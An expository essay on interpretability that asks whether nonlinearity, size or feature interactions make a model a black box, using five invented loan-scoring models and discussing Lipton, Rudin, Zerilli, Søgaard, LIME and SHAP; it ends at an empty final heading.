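# What makes a model a black box: nonlinearity, number of features, and the need for post-hoc explanation

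## Features, linearity and what people mean by a black box

In machine learning, a model is a black box if people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot tell why it gives those outputs. Doboszewski and Elder (2026) describe the term in much the same way in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*. Writers disagree about what makes a model a black box. Some point to the shape of the model, in particular any departure from a simple weighted sum. Others point to the number of inputs, or to the way the effect of one input depends on another, and some use the term for models that a company or a state keeps secret. Lenders, hospitals and courts use models that people struggle to understand, and researchers have developed methods to explain the predictions of such models. Which models need those methods depends on how a black box is defined.

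### Linear models, additive models and interactions

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to past examples, such as old loans and whether the borrowers repaid them. Each input variable is a feature: an applicant's income is one, and so is the number of times a word occurs in a document. The numbers that training fixes are the model's parameters. A linear model has one parameter per feature, called a weight, plus a constant called the intercept. It multiplies each feature by its weight and adds everything up to give a score:

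score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

In a linear model, a feature's weight is the amount the score changes when that feature rises by one unit and the other features stay fixed. Räz (2024) points out in *ML interpretability* that linear models are the only models in which the same change in an input produces the same change in the output everywhere.

An additive model is also a sum, with one function per feature, but each function may be curved. Linear models are the special case in which every function is a straight line. *GLM, GAM and more*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, gives the example of temperature and cycling. Warmer weather makes people keener to ride up to about 25 degrees Celsius, after which their keenness levels off and then falls. A linear model can't represent this pattern with its single weight for temperature, so a curve is needed.

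Additive models leave out interactions. Two features interact when the effect of one on the score depends on the value of the other. In Molnar's fitted model of bicycle rentals, one extra degree adds 74.5 rentals on a day off but only 40.1 on a working day, so no curve for temperature alone can be right for both kinds of day. Molnar's model includes this interaction by adding a column to the data, temperature multiplied by a working-day flag, and fitting an ordinary weighted sum over all the columns. The model is linear in this longer list of columns but not in the original quantities, so whether a model is linear depends on what counts as a feature. For the loan models below, only the original quantities count.

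Many models have to output a probability, and a weighted sum can fall below 0 or rise above 1. A link function connects the two scales. In logistic regression, the most common model of this type, it is the S-shaped curve that turns a score into a probability (statisticians strictly give the name to the inverse of this curve):

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Logistic regression converts a score into a probability along a curve, with a score of 0 becoming 50%. The probability always rises with the score, so the curve doesn't change the ranking of applicants or whether a feature raises or lowers the result. People therefore usually class logistic regression as a linear model, judging linearity by the score. According to Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the credit-scoring company FICO trains its models by logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason.

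### Five models of a loan decision

Five invented models of the same loan decision allow a comparison of the definitions case by case.

Model A is linear with three features: yearly income and existing debt, both in thousands of dollars, and the number of late payments in the past two years.

score = −1 + 0.05 × income − 0.10 × debt − 0.8 × late payments

An applicant who earns $60,000, owes $10,000 and has paid late once scores −1 + 3.0 − 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2, which the logistic curve converts to a 55% chance of repayment. The lender approves anyone above 50%, so this applicant gets the loan. With a debt of $15,000, the score would have been −0.3 and the probability 43%, and the lender would have refused. An extra $20,000 of income always adds one point to the score, but the effect on the probability varies. It raises this applicant's chance of repayment from 55% to 77%, but for someone who already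 scores 3.2, the chance rises only from 96.1% to 98.5%.

Model B has the same form but uses 3,000 features, which are the three from model A and 2,997 more from the applicant's bank records, such as monthly spending in each category of shop. None of its weights is zero.

Model C is additive and uses the same three features as A, but its penalty for debt is U-shaped. The penalty is smallest at $10,000 and grows on both sides, because someone who has never borrowed has no record of repaying and someone who has borrowed heavily may be overstretched.

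score = −1 + 0.05 × income − 0.8 × late payments − 0.01 × (debt − 10)²

An extra $1,000 of debt raises the score by 0.09 for an applicant who owes $5,000 and lowers it by 0.31 for one who owes $25,000.

Model D has two yes/no flags and outputs 1 (approve) if exactly one of them is set. The first flag records that the address on the form matches the bank's records, and the second that the applicant reports having moved in the past year. The lender expects the address to match unless the applicant has moved, so it declines applications where the two flags are inconsistent. Setting the first flag raises the output from 0 to 1 when the second is off, and lowers it from 1 to 0 when the second is on.

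Model E is a neural network that uses the same 3,000 features as model B. It has a layer of 100 units. Each unit computes its own weighted sum of all the features and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The score is a weighted sum of the 100 outputs. Because all the features together determine whether a unit outputs zero, the effect of any one feature depends on the others.

| Model | Features | Parameters | Linear | Additive | Interactions |
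|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, short weighted sum | 3 | 4 | yes | yes | none |
| B, long weighted sum | 3,000 | 3,001 | yes | yes | none |
| C, sum with one curve | 3 | 5 | no | yes | none |
| D, exactly one of two flags | 2 | 4 (one output per case) | no | no | one pair |
| E, neural network | 3,000 | 300,201 | no | no | among many features |

### Hidden from view, or visible and not understood

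The lender that owns model A can publish its four parameters or keep them secret. If it keeps them secret, the applicant learns only the decision, though an employee of the lender can still do the sum on paper. Under the access definition, a model is a black box if someone withholds its workings from the observer, so A is a black box to the applicant but not to the employee.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, defines a black box as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary, and some models are both. If a complicated model is published, an analyst at least knows its variables and form and can study its parts, but the analyst may not even be able to run a simple model that its owner keeps secret. Rudin's example of a secret model is COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a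 defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS also shows how loosely people use the word "complicated", since Rudin's appendix describes it as a model that seems proprietary but not complicated, while the main text uses its 130 or more input factors to illustrate the dangers of overly complicated black boxes.

Keeping a small model secret does little to protect it if outsiders can run it freely. Someone who could submit invented applicants to model A and see the probabilities would need only four of them to recover the model. An applicant with zero for every feature would reveal the intercept, and three more that each change one feature would reveal the weights. Model B would take 3,001 applicants. Rudin observes that this gives companies a reason to make proprietary models more complicated than they need to be.

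Other definitions combine the two senses. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) calls a predictor a black box if its internals are unknown to the observer, or "known but uninterpretable by humans". Its examples include neural networks, but also mixtures of old software and hand-written expert rules. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018), by the same team of six, first describes black boxes as systems that hide their internal logic from the user, but its formal section defines them by reasoning that humans cannot understand. A secret copy of model A would be a black box under the first description, taken literally, but not under the formal definition.

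Jenna Burrell's 2016 classification, which Doboszewski and Elder summarise, identifies three sources of opacity: corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. An applicant who receives all of model A's weights but has never learned to read a formula faces the second. In principle, disclosure can remove the first source and teaching can remove the second. The argument over linearity, size and interactions concerns the third, where a trained reader who has every parameter still cannot say why the model gave its answer.

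### Two ways to understand a visible model

Lipton defines transparency as the opposite of "blackbox-ness" and divides it by what a person is supposed to understand. (One of the divisions concerns the training algorithm and has no bearing on a finished model.)

Simulatability applies to the whole model. A model is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, though the limits of human thought keep the range of possible answers fairly narrow. Model A needs only three multiplications and passes easily, as do C and D. At ten seconds per multiplication, B would take more than eight hours for a single applicant, and E almost five weeks without a break. Lipton adds that a large model can need few steps for each prediction. A decision tree, which sorts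 cases by a branching series of questions, can contain 1,023 questions but use only ten of them for any one applicant. Whether such a tree is simulatable depends on whether the person wants to understand the whole model or check one decision.

A model is decomposable if each of its parts (every input, parameter and calculation) has a meaning that someone can state by itself. Model B does well by this standard because each weight is the number of points that one kind of spending adds or takes away. But the features must be meaningful too, so B would fail if the lender had replaced its columns with anonymous codes. Lipton also warns against reading too much into a weight. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity, since people at high risk are more likely to get the vaccine.

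Model B is decomposable but not simulatable, so whether it counts as interpretable depends on which property is used. Lipton relies on simulatability to argue that linear models are not inherently interpretable, while defenders of linear models tend to have something like decomposability in mind.

### Explanations made after training

When people cannot understand a model directly, they can run a separate procedure on it after training to explain its behaviour. Lipton calls this post-hoc explanation. The explanation may be a rule. For a 22-year-old without a job or a car who asks for a loan of 10,000, the method of Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues might report that the model refuses anyone aged 25 or under who has no job and wants more than 5,000, and that having both a job as a clerk and a car would reverse the decision. More often the explanation is an attribution, which gives each feature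 a number for its share in one prediction. LIME and SHAP, two attribution methods, come up throughout the literature. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model computes. Rudin opposes post-hoc explanation, arguing that no explanation of a complicated model can be completely faithful.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which imitates a model's behaviour near one case. LIME first rewrites the case as a list of pieces that are present or absent, such as the words of a document. It then makes many copies with pieces removed at random, runs the original model on each copy and records the output. Each copy gets a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original case and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance, so closer copies count for more.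 Finally, LIME fits a linear model to the recorded outputs by minimising the weighted squared error, with a cap on the number of pieces used. The result is a short list of pieces with signed coefficients. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any model that one can run.

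SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), introduced by Lundberg and Lee (2017) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, divides the difference between a model's average prediction and its prediction for one case among the features. It starts from the average, reveals the features one at a time, and records how much the expected prediction changes at each step. The order can matter, so SHAP averages the changes over all possible orders. For Model D, suppose that each flag is set for half of all applicants, independently of the other, so that the average output is 0.5. Take an applicant with a matching address who has not moved, for whom the output is 1. Revealing the first flag leaves the expectation at 0.5, and revealing the second raises it to 1. In the reverse order, the first flag produces the increase. Each flag therefore receives 0.25, and 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1. SHAP gives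 each feature one such number, and the average prediction plus these numbers always equals the prediction for the case. Lundberg and Lee prove that SHAP is the only additive attribution with this property and two others: a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's number never falls when a change to the model increases its contribution or leaves it the same. For a linear model with independent features, the numbers follow directly from the weights. Lundberg and Lee also write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, but this leaves open what counts as simple.

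### The dispute

If the lender publishes every parameter of B, C, D and E, none of them is a black box under the access definition. The remaining definitions conflict.

Under the nonlinearity definition, a model is a black box if its output is not a weighted sum of its features (or, for a logistic model, if its score is not). C, D and E are black boxes, but B is not, despite its 3,000 weights. Under the size definition, a model is a black box if it has more features or parameters than a person can take in. B and E are black boxes, but C and D are not, since anyone can work them out in a minute. Under the interaction definition, a model is a black box if nobody can state its features' effects one or two at a time. Only E is a black box in this sense, because B and C have no interactions and a four-row table fully describes the single interacting pair in D. A stricter version that required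 stating effects one at a time would also include D.

Current usage does not settle which property makes a model a black box. The survey by Guidotti and colleagues lists decision trees, rules and linear models as the recognised interpretable kinds, and the first two are not linear. It also reports that researchers generally estimate a model's complexity by its size. Neural networks, the standard example of a black box, are nonlinear, large and full of interactions, so E cannot show which property is responsible. According to Doboszewski and Elder, Anders Søgaard's 2023 analysis of neural networks considers size and nonlinearity as separate candidates, along with three others. Telling the candidates apart requires models that have one property without the rest, such as B, which is large and linear, and C and D, which are small and nonlinear.

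## The view that nonlinear structure makes a model a black box

Papers on neural networks often attribute the difficulty of understanding these models to nonlinearity. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek, Wiegand and Müller, 2017) says that people usually apply deep networks as black boxes "because of their nested non-linear structure". *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) contrasts such networks with linear models, which "readily provide explanations in terms of input variables". The argument for this view is that a person who looks at only one part of a model can learn less from it if the model is nonlinear.

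### What a single weight reveals

In model A, an extra $10,000 of debt lowers the score by 1 point for every applicant. In model C, the effect depends on how much the applicant already owes, so it can't be summarized by a single number. The same $10,000 raises the score by 1 point for someone with no debt, makes no difference to someone who owes $5,000, and lowers the score by 3 points for someone who owes $20,000.

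Räz describes the advantage of linear models as local-to-global inference, meaning that someone who knows how a linear model behaves at one point knows how it behaves everywhere. Suppose an analyst tests C on an applicant who owes $5,000 and finds that another $1,000 of debt adds 0.09 to the score. The analyst would then expect another $30,000 to add 2.7 points, but it lowers the score by 6. In the same test on A, another $1,000 lowers the score by 0.10, and another $30,000 lowers it by 3 points, exactly as the analyst would expect.

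The inference holds no matter how many features a linear model has. An analyst can learn how pharmacy spending counts in model B by reading one weight and ignoring the other 2,999. In model E, the answer depends on the rest of the applicant's record. On this view, B is not a black box because an analyst can understand any part of it without understanding the whole model.

Under a strict version of the view, which requires the probability rather than the score to be linear, even model A would be a black box. In *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues show how logistic weights can mislead people who read them as changes in probability. In their example, one more unit of a feature with a weight of 1.61 raises Alice's risk from 10% to 35.7% and Bob's from 25% to 62.5%, so only Bob passes the 50% threshold for high risk. They propose replacing the S-shaped curve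 with a straight line cut off at 0 and 1, so that the extra unit adds 31 percentage points for both.

### Zerilli's three grades of access

Zerilli's *Explaining machine learning decisions* builds the argument into a scheme with three grades. A model is tractable if it is a closed system of operations that a computer can carry out. All models are tractable, including E, since anyone who has its 300,201 parameters can check every step of the arithmetic. Zerilli takes this idea from Leslie's *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019), the Alan Turing Institute's guide for the British public sector, where it is called the "mathematical glass box". Leslie contrasts it with a semantic explanation, an account of what each part of the model does to produce the output, which checking E's arithmetic does not provide.

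Zerilli calls a model intelligible if a person can inspect it part by part, and fathomable if a person can take in the whole model at once. Lipton calls the second property simulatability. A model is fathomable if it is linear and has few features. A linear model stops being fathomable as the number of features grows, but Zerilli holds that it stays intelligible "so long as linearity is a feature of the model". Model A is therefore fathomable, B is intelligible, and E is only tractable.

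Zerilli also distinguishes two reasons why people fail to understand a model. He says a large linear model is obscure only because human attention and working memory are limited. He considers a neural network opaque, in a sense, "in principle", because it is practically impossible to see how its inputs relate to its outputs and to disentangle the effects of many interacting inputs. This only weakly supports the claim that the opacity is in principle, because what is practically impossible also depends on human limits.

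David Marr's work, which Zerilli cites, offers a better basis for the distinction. In 1977 Marr separated phenomena that a scientist can analyse task by task from those that arise from many simultaneous processes "whose interaction is its own simplest description". If E is of the second type, no shorter account of it exists, however patient the reader or good their memory. But the same could be true of B if no pattern runs through its 3,000 weights. B is easier to inspect because its features do not interact, so each weight makes sense without the others. Zerilli's own reason, that interacting inputs are hard to disentangle, also supports the interaction definition at least as well as the nonlinearity definition.

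### Linearity among other criteria

Other writers list linearity as one criterion among several. Leslie, for example, gives three reasons why people can interpret the simplest possible model, a regression with one input, y = a + bx. The first is linearity, meaning that the output changes at the constant rate b. The second is monotonicity, meaning that raising the input always moves the output in the same direction. The third is non-complexity, meaning that the model has few enough features and interactions, and a simple enough function, for a person to see what each part contributes to the outcome.

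Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, call a model inscrutable when its rules are "so complex, numerous, and interdependent that they defy practical inspection". They relate this complexity to four mathematical properties: linearity, monotonicity, continuity (the absence of sudden jumps) and dimensionality (the number of variables). Each affects how well a person can work through the model mentally, either completely or for a few inputs at a time. Nonlinearity makes this harder even when the operation is simple, as in their example of exponential growth. But in their account a linear model can also become inscrutable if it has so many variables that people lose track of them.

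Under both accounts, a model can be nonlinear without being a black box. Both leave open how nonlinear a model can be before people can no longer understand it, and monotonicity provides part of the answer.

### How monotonicity can rescue a nonlinear model

Hall, Ambati and Phan (2017), in *Ideas on interpreting machine learning*, rank models by linearity and monotonicity together. Linear, monotonic functions come first, as "probably the most interpretable class of models". Nonlinear functions that are still monotonic come next, and the article calls them "highly interpretable and often suitable for use in regulated applications". Functions that are neither linear nor monotonic are the hardest to interpret, because the effect of a change can vary in both size and direction. (A weighted sum of the original features is always monotonic, since each weight has one sign. Hall and colleagues mention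 linear functions that are not monotonic, but these come from a method that first builds new columns out of the features.)

Suppose the lender changes model A so that each extra $1,000 of income adds 0.05 to the score up to an income of $100,000 and only 0.01 after that. The model is no longer linear. An extra $20,000 adds 1 point for someone on $60,000 and 0.2 for someone on $120,000, so the lender can't give one figure for the effect of income, but it can still tell every applicant that more income raises the score.

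A weaker kind of local-to-global inference is also still possible. If a lender's model is monotonic in every feature and approves one applicant, it must also approve everyone who is at least as good on every feature. In Leslie's example, a monotonic model can't select candidate B and reject candidate A if A scored higher on an entrance exam and they are otherwise equal. The guarantee holds even if features interact, provided that no interaction reverses the direction of an effect. For example, a late payment might lower the score more for someone deep in debt, as long as it never raises anyone's score.

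Lenders have a legal reason to want monotonic models. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act and Equal Credit Opportunity Act require them to tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. The Federal Reserve Board has advised that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. Selbst and Barocas report that credit scorers widely constrain their models to be monotonic so that they can generate these "reason codes" automatically. The lender compares the applicant with an ideal customer, ranks the variables by the size of the gap, and reports the top four.

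Model C shows how this procedure can fail. It scores applicants highest when they owe $10,000, and it subtracts 1 point both from an applicant who owes nothing and from one who owes $20,000. Both would receive "debt" as a reason, although the first would gain points by borrowing and the second by repaying. Because the curve has only one turning point, the lender could fix the problem with two codes, "too little debt" and "too much debt". A curve that rose and fell ten times would need many more codes, and applicants would struggle to use them.

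Even for a monotonic model, the procedure may not identify the reason for a refusal. Selbst and Barocas discuss an applicant who falls one point short on a scorecard with eight factors. A slightly better value on any of the eight would have reversed the decision, so choosing four as the principal reasons would be arbitrary. Such a scorecard can be linear, with weights that show how much each feature contributes, but no single weight explains a narrow refusal that results from many contributions.

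### Small nonlinear models that people can follow

Many models that are neither linear nor monotonic are easy to understand. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, offers a counterexample to Zerilli. It starts with a small, transparent model that outputs a probability, and adds a rule that returns "confident" if the probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2, and "not confident" otherwise.

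For applicants who owe $10,000 and have paid late once, the rule applied to model A returns "confident" for incomes below about $28,300 or above about $83,700. A $20,000 rise in income can therefore remove the label (from $20,000 to $40,000), leave it unchanged (from $40,000 to $60,000) or add it (from $70,000 to $90,000). The combined model is nonlinear, discontinuous and non-monotonic, so the fallback to monotonicity doesn't help. Yet anyone who can follow A can follow the rule. Søgaard concludes that nonlinearity is not a source of this kind of opacity, and argues elsewhere in the paper that size is.

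Lenders have used rules with the same properties. Selbst and Barocas quote a scorecard, described by Taylor, that awarded points for time at the current address. Applicants with less than six months there received 39 points, those with between six months and about a year and a half received 30, and those with up to about three and a half years received 27. The score did not return to 39 until seven and a half years. Selbst and Barocas describe this system as complex in all four of their senses, but they acknowledge that a paragraph is enough to convey its full complexity. An applicant can look up the points in seconds but can't find a sensible reason why a new arrival should be a better risk than someone who has stayed for two years. Selbst and Barocas use a separate term for this, "nonintuitive", and a linear model can also be nonintuitive if it gives weight to something that seems irrelevant.

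Räz points out that small decision trees typically lack linearity, smoothness, continuity and monotonicity, although researchers count them among the most interpretable models. People read a linear model from the bottom up, starting with the effect of each feature, and a tree from the top down, starting with how it divides the cases into groups. A reader can't infer from one branch what happens in another, so local-to-global inference fails completely, but in a tree with six branches the reader can look at all six. Räz concludes that a low degree of what Selbst and Barocas call inscrutability is compatible with interpretability.

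### Where random forests belong

Zerilli's table places two kinds of nonlinear model, boosted decision trees and random forests, in the intermediate group, as tractable and intelligible. Both are usually large. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, sometimes thousands, and boosting adds up trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. Leslie, however, classes random forests as black boxes, and the ICO's *Annexe 2*, a list of techniques from the UK's data-protection regulator, warns of "very low levels of interpretability". The ICO developed its guidance with the Alan Turing Institute, which also published Leslie's guide, so the two sources are not independent.

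| Model type | Linear | Zerilli | Leslie | ICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | yes | fathomable if simple | not opaque | high interpretability |
| Single decision tree | no | not a serious problem | not opaque | high if small |
| Random forest | no | intelligible | black box | can be very low |
| Support vector machine | usually not | tractable only | black box | low |
| Neural network | no | tractable only | black box | very low |

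None of the three sources sorts models by linearity alone, since all of them accept single decision trees. The ICO rates linear regression highly because it is linear and monotonic, but adds that more features can lower the rating. It praises small trees because they can handle nonlinearity and interactions while remaining interpretable. It gives random forests a low rating partly because they select data and features at random, combine many trees, and may have hundreds or thousands of nodes in a single tree. A forest is no more nonlinear than one of its trees, so nonlinearity cannot explain why the ICO rates the two so differently.

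Zerilli's placement of forests also weakens his distinction between inspecting a model in parts and not being able to inspect it at all. A person can read any one tree in a forest, but it casts only one of hundreds of votes, and the same feature may count for an applicant in one tree and against them in another. If reading the trees one at a time makes a forest intelligible, then reading the units of model E one at a time should make E intelligible, since each unit is only a weighted sum with a cut-off at zero. Søgaard similarly objects that neural networks can generally be translated into decision trees, so it is unclear in what sense they are less open to inspection. Søgaard thinks only size can resolve this puzzle.

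### What a defender can reply

A defender of Zerilli can reply that Søgaard's counterexample treats a sufficient condition as a necessary one. Zerilli writes that linearity keeps a model intelligible, and Søgaard infers that, by this standard, the "confident" rule must be unintelligible because it is nonlinear. But Zerilli blames the inscrutability of deep networks on nonlinear relationships combined with extremely large feature spaces, and the rule has only the first. On this reading, Zerilli's position survives the rule as a counterexample, and also survives small trees and the address scorecard. Random forests remain a problem for it, and the simplest repair would be to group them with neural networks, as Leslie does.

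The defender may also say that one bend is harmless but that bends accumulate when a network feeds the output of one nonlinear step into the next. Søgaard answers with a chain of two steps. The first turns x into 3x + 4 if x is above 30 and otherwise leaves it alone. If the result is above 15, the second step multiplies it by 4 and adds 3. If not, the chain returns the original x. A reader can work out the whole function in a minute:

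- for x up to 15, the output is x;
- for x above 15 and up to 30, it is 4x + 3;
- for x above 30, it is 12x + 19.

This chain jumps at both thresholds, from 15 to 63 and from 123 to 379, so in one respect it is harder to follow than the units of model E, which bend without jumping. Søgaard concedes that longer chains are harder to trace, but attributes this to their length, which is a form of size.

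The defender can answer with model B, which has 3,000 features but whose weights are as easy to read one at a time as those of model A. Size therefore does not prevent inspection by parts in a linear model. In a network like E, the number of cases to inspect can grow much faster than the number of units. E is an ordinary weighted sum for any fixed pattern of units that output zero, but 100 units allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰. A linear model of any size uses the same weighted sum for every input. Size thus hinders inspection more in some nonlinear models than in linear ones, so size alone does not explain the whole difference.

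Linearity guarantees that each feature's effect on the score is a single number that applies to every applicant and can be read without the rest of the model. Nonlinearity removes this guarantee, but people may still understand the model if it is small, or at least know the direction of each effect if it is monotonic. Even in a large model the loss can be limited, because someone could still read a sum of 3,000 curves one curve at a time. Model C's curved penalty for debt therefore does not by itself make it a black box.

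## The view that size makes a model a black box

If the lender publishes all 3,001 parameters of model B, an applicant can look up how much any kind of spending raises or lowers the score. But an applicant who asks why B refused the loan wants to know how 3,000 contributions added up to less than zero, and can't learn that from any single weight. Zerilli would still call B intelligible because a person can inspect it part by part, but on the size view B is a black box even though it is linear.

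### Long sums and compact networks

Lipton argues that a linear model, a list of rules or a decision tree with enough features, rules or branches could be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network. Lipton's standard here is simulatability, so the comparison depends on how much a person has to work through.

An invented network with two units and the three features of model A shows how small a neural network can be:

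unit 1 = income − 2 × debt − 20, or 0 if this is negative

unit 2 = debt + 10 × late payments − 15, or 0 if this is negative

score = −0.3 + 0.05 × unit 1 − 0.1 × unit 2

For the applicant who earns $60,000, owes $10,000 and has paid late once, unit 1 outputs 20, unit 2 outputs 5, and the score is 0.2, the same as under model A. Unit 1 measures the income left after subtracting $20,000 and twice the debt, and unit 2 measures how far debt and late payments together exceed a tolerated level. The network is nonlinear, and an extra $1,000 of income doesn't change the score of an applicant whose unit 1 is well below the cut-off. But a person can run the network with at most eight multiplications, while model B takes 3,000.

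Lipton allows a "reasonable" time to vary by several orders of magnitude. B has only three orders of magnitude more features than A, so there is plenty of room to disagree about whether B meets that standard.

Keeping a model linear can also make it longer. Lipton observes that linear models often match the accuracy of neural networks only after people have heavily engineered their features, whereas networks tend to work on raw or lightly processed ones. Lipton objects that engineered features are hard to understand, but they can also be numerous. If the lender gave B a column for the product of every pair of its features, as Molnar did for temperature and working days, the sum would grow by almost 4.5 million terms and still be linear in the longer list of columns.

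In the LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues apply the argument to single predictions. If hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly, they write, nobody can reasonably expect a user to understand the prediction, "even if individual weights can be inspected". They conclude that a linear or additive model may or may not be interpretable, depending partly on the audience. This argument appeals to common sense about human limits. Most people would accept it for 3,000 features, but it doesn't establish where between three and 3,000 a prediction becomes too hard to understand. Experiments on people have compared linear models with two and eight features, far fewer than Ribeiro and colleagues have in mind.

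### Three ways to count

A model's size can mean the number of features in the data, the number of features the model gives a non-zero weight, or the number of parameters. The last two are almost the same in a linear model but differ widely in a neural network, because every feature has a separate weight for each unit.

| Model | Features in the data | Features used | Parameters | Multiplications per prediction |
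|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Two-unit network | 3 | 3 | 11 | 8 |
| B | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,001 | 3,000 |
| B cut to ten features | 3,000 | 10 | 11, leaving out the zeros | 10 |
| E | 3,000 | 3,000 | 300,201 | 300,100 |

The number of features in the data matters least to a reader. If the lender collects 3,000 facts about each applicant but the model uses only ten, a person can work out its prediction by hand in two minutes. A linear model with few non-zero weights is called sparse, and making a model sparse is the usual way to shorten one that is too long.

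A common way to do it is the lasso, which chooses the weights that minimise

prediction error + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

The second term penalizes every weight, so a feature that does little to reduce the error ends up with a weight of exactly zero. Raising λ removes more features. LIME uses the lasso to cap the number of pieces in its explanations. The lasso picks which pieces of the case to include, and then a least-squares fit that gives closer copies more influence sets the coefficients of those pieces. In an example with images, the cap is ten pieces, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest it could be as large as the user can handle.

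*The Price of Interpretability* (Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues, 2019) extends this way of counting to other models. It defines a model's complexity as the smallest number of simple steps needed to build it from an empty one. If each step changes one weight, a linear model's complexity is its number of non-zero weights. If each step adds one question to a decision tree, the tree's complexity is its number of questions. The "price" is the accuracy lost by keeping complexity under a chosen limit.

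In one of their examples, a linear model estimates children's ages from height and weight, both rescaled, with a mean squared error of 0.25. Their figures imply that the best model using height alone has an error of about 0.42. Even the two-feature model needs some explanation, because its coefficient for weight is negative (−0.94) although heavier children tend to be older. Height and weight are so closely correlated that this coefficient means little without the one for height.

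Bertsimas and colleagues also argue that models of the same size can differ in how easy they are to follow. They compare two decision trees that sort 50 iris flowers into two species. Each tree has three questions and misclassifies two flowers. In one tree, the first question already separates the species well, while in the other it leaves many errors for later questions to correct. They judge the tree with the better first question easier to follow, and call the number of steps an incomplete measure of interpretability. They base this judgment on intuition and did not test it with readers.

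### When no short list exists

Sparsity works only if a few features carry most of the information. Suppose income, debt and late payments contribute −0.5 to an applicant's score under model B, and each of the 2,997 bank-record features moves the score by 0.02, with 1,530 pushing it up and 1,467 pushing it down. Together the bank-record features add 1.26, so the score is 0.76 and the lender approves the loan. Any ten of them add at most 0.2, which would raise the score only to −0.3, and the lender would refuse the loan, so a list of ten would be easy to read but could not account for the decision.

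Grouping the features partly solves this problem. Because B has no interactions, the lender can add up the contributions under headings such as food, travel and housing, and the subtotals will be exact. An applicant may then learn that travel added 0.4 and housing subtracted 0.1. This is an advantage of a long linear model over a network with as many features. However, it requires features that fall into meaningful groups, and the applicant may still ask why travel added 0.4.

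### Søgaard's test

Søgaard offers the most systematic argument that size makes a model a black box, and begins by distinguishing two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it predicts a certain output from a certain input. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how, in general, its training data led to its parameters. A doctor can likewise explain a cancer diagnosis by the input, pointing to a patch on an x-ray, or by past data, recalling earlier patients with the same symptoms.

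Writers have blamed five properties of neural networks for their opacity, and Søgaard asks which of them is sufficient for either kind of opacity. Søgaard adds one property at a time to a small model that people already understand and checks whether the model becomes opaque. Removing a property from a network would be a poor test, because its other properties could still make it opaque.

The starting models are a small decision tree and a small Naive Bayes classifier. Naive Bayes estimates from past cases how common each class is and how often each feature occurs within each class. To classify a new case, it multiplies these figures for each class. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the classifier is linear.

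| Property | Meaning | Sufficient for inference-opacity | Sufficient for training-opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | very many parameters | yes | no |
| Continuity | calculates with continuous values | no | no |
| Nonlinearity | has nonlinear decision boundaries | no | no |
| Instrumentality | uses internal variables with no defined meaning | no | no |
| Incrementality | learns from batches of data in a random order | no | yes, unless the order cannot affect the result |

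Continuity does not make a model a black box, because Naive Bayes works with continuous probabilities and people can follow it. To test instrumentality, Søgaard considers a decision tree that splits on an object's mass, treated as shorthand for volume times density. One compound variable does not make the tree opaque, and Søgaard thinks the units of a network differ from it only in combining more inputs.

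Nonlinearity can't be what makes a model a black box, because decision trees are nonlinear and aren't black boxes. Søgaard's example outputs 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes and 0 for blue cylinders and red boxes, the same pattern as model D. The cut-off in a network's units is also familiar, since simple tax systems use one.

Søgaard's chain of two such steps is also easy to trace. If x is above 30, the first step turns it into 3x + 4. If the result is above 15, the second step multiplies it by 4 and adds 3.

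| Input | After the first step | After the second step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 83 |
| 40 | 124 | 499 |

Doubling the input from 10 to 20 multiplies the output by about eight, and doubling it again multiplies the output by six. The output is far from proportional to the input, but a reader can identify the threshold that causes each jump.

Size is the only property that passes the test for inference-opacity. Søgaard anticipates the objection that a reader could go through a million-parameter Naive Bayes model one parameter at a time, and replies that many problems have no sparse solution. Four positive words may outweigh two negative ones in a 50-word film review, and eight may outweigh four in a 100-word review. As reviews get longer, the number of words that matter soon exceeds what a person can hold in short-term memory.

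This example supports a narrower conclusion than the one Søgaard draws. Longer reviews don't require a larger model, because the number of parameters depends on the vocabulary. A classifier with a million parameters uses only a few of them on a short review. As Ribeiro and colleagues remark, a prediction is hard to understand when many features contribute to it, and a large total number of parameters does not guarantee that many will. Lipton likewise distinguishes the size of a model from the work needed for one prediction. However, Søgaard's definition concerns why a model gives its outputs "in general", and understanding every possible prediction does require considering the whole vocabulary.

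### What adding one property can miss

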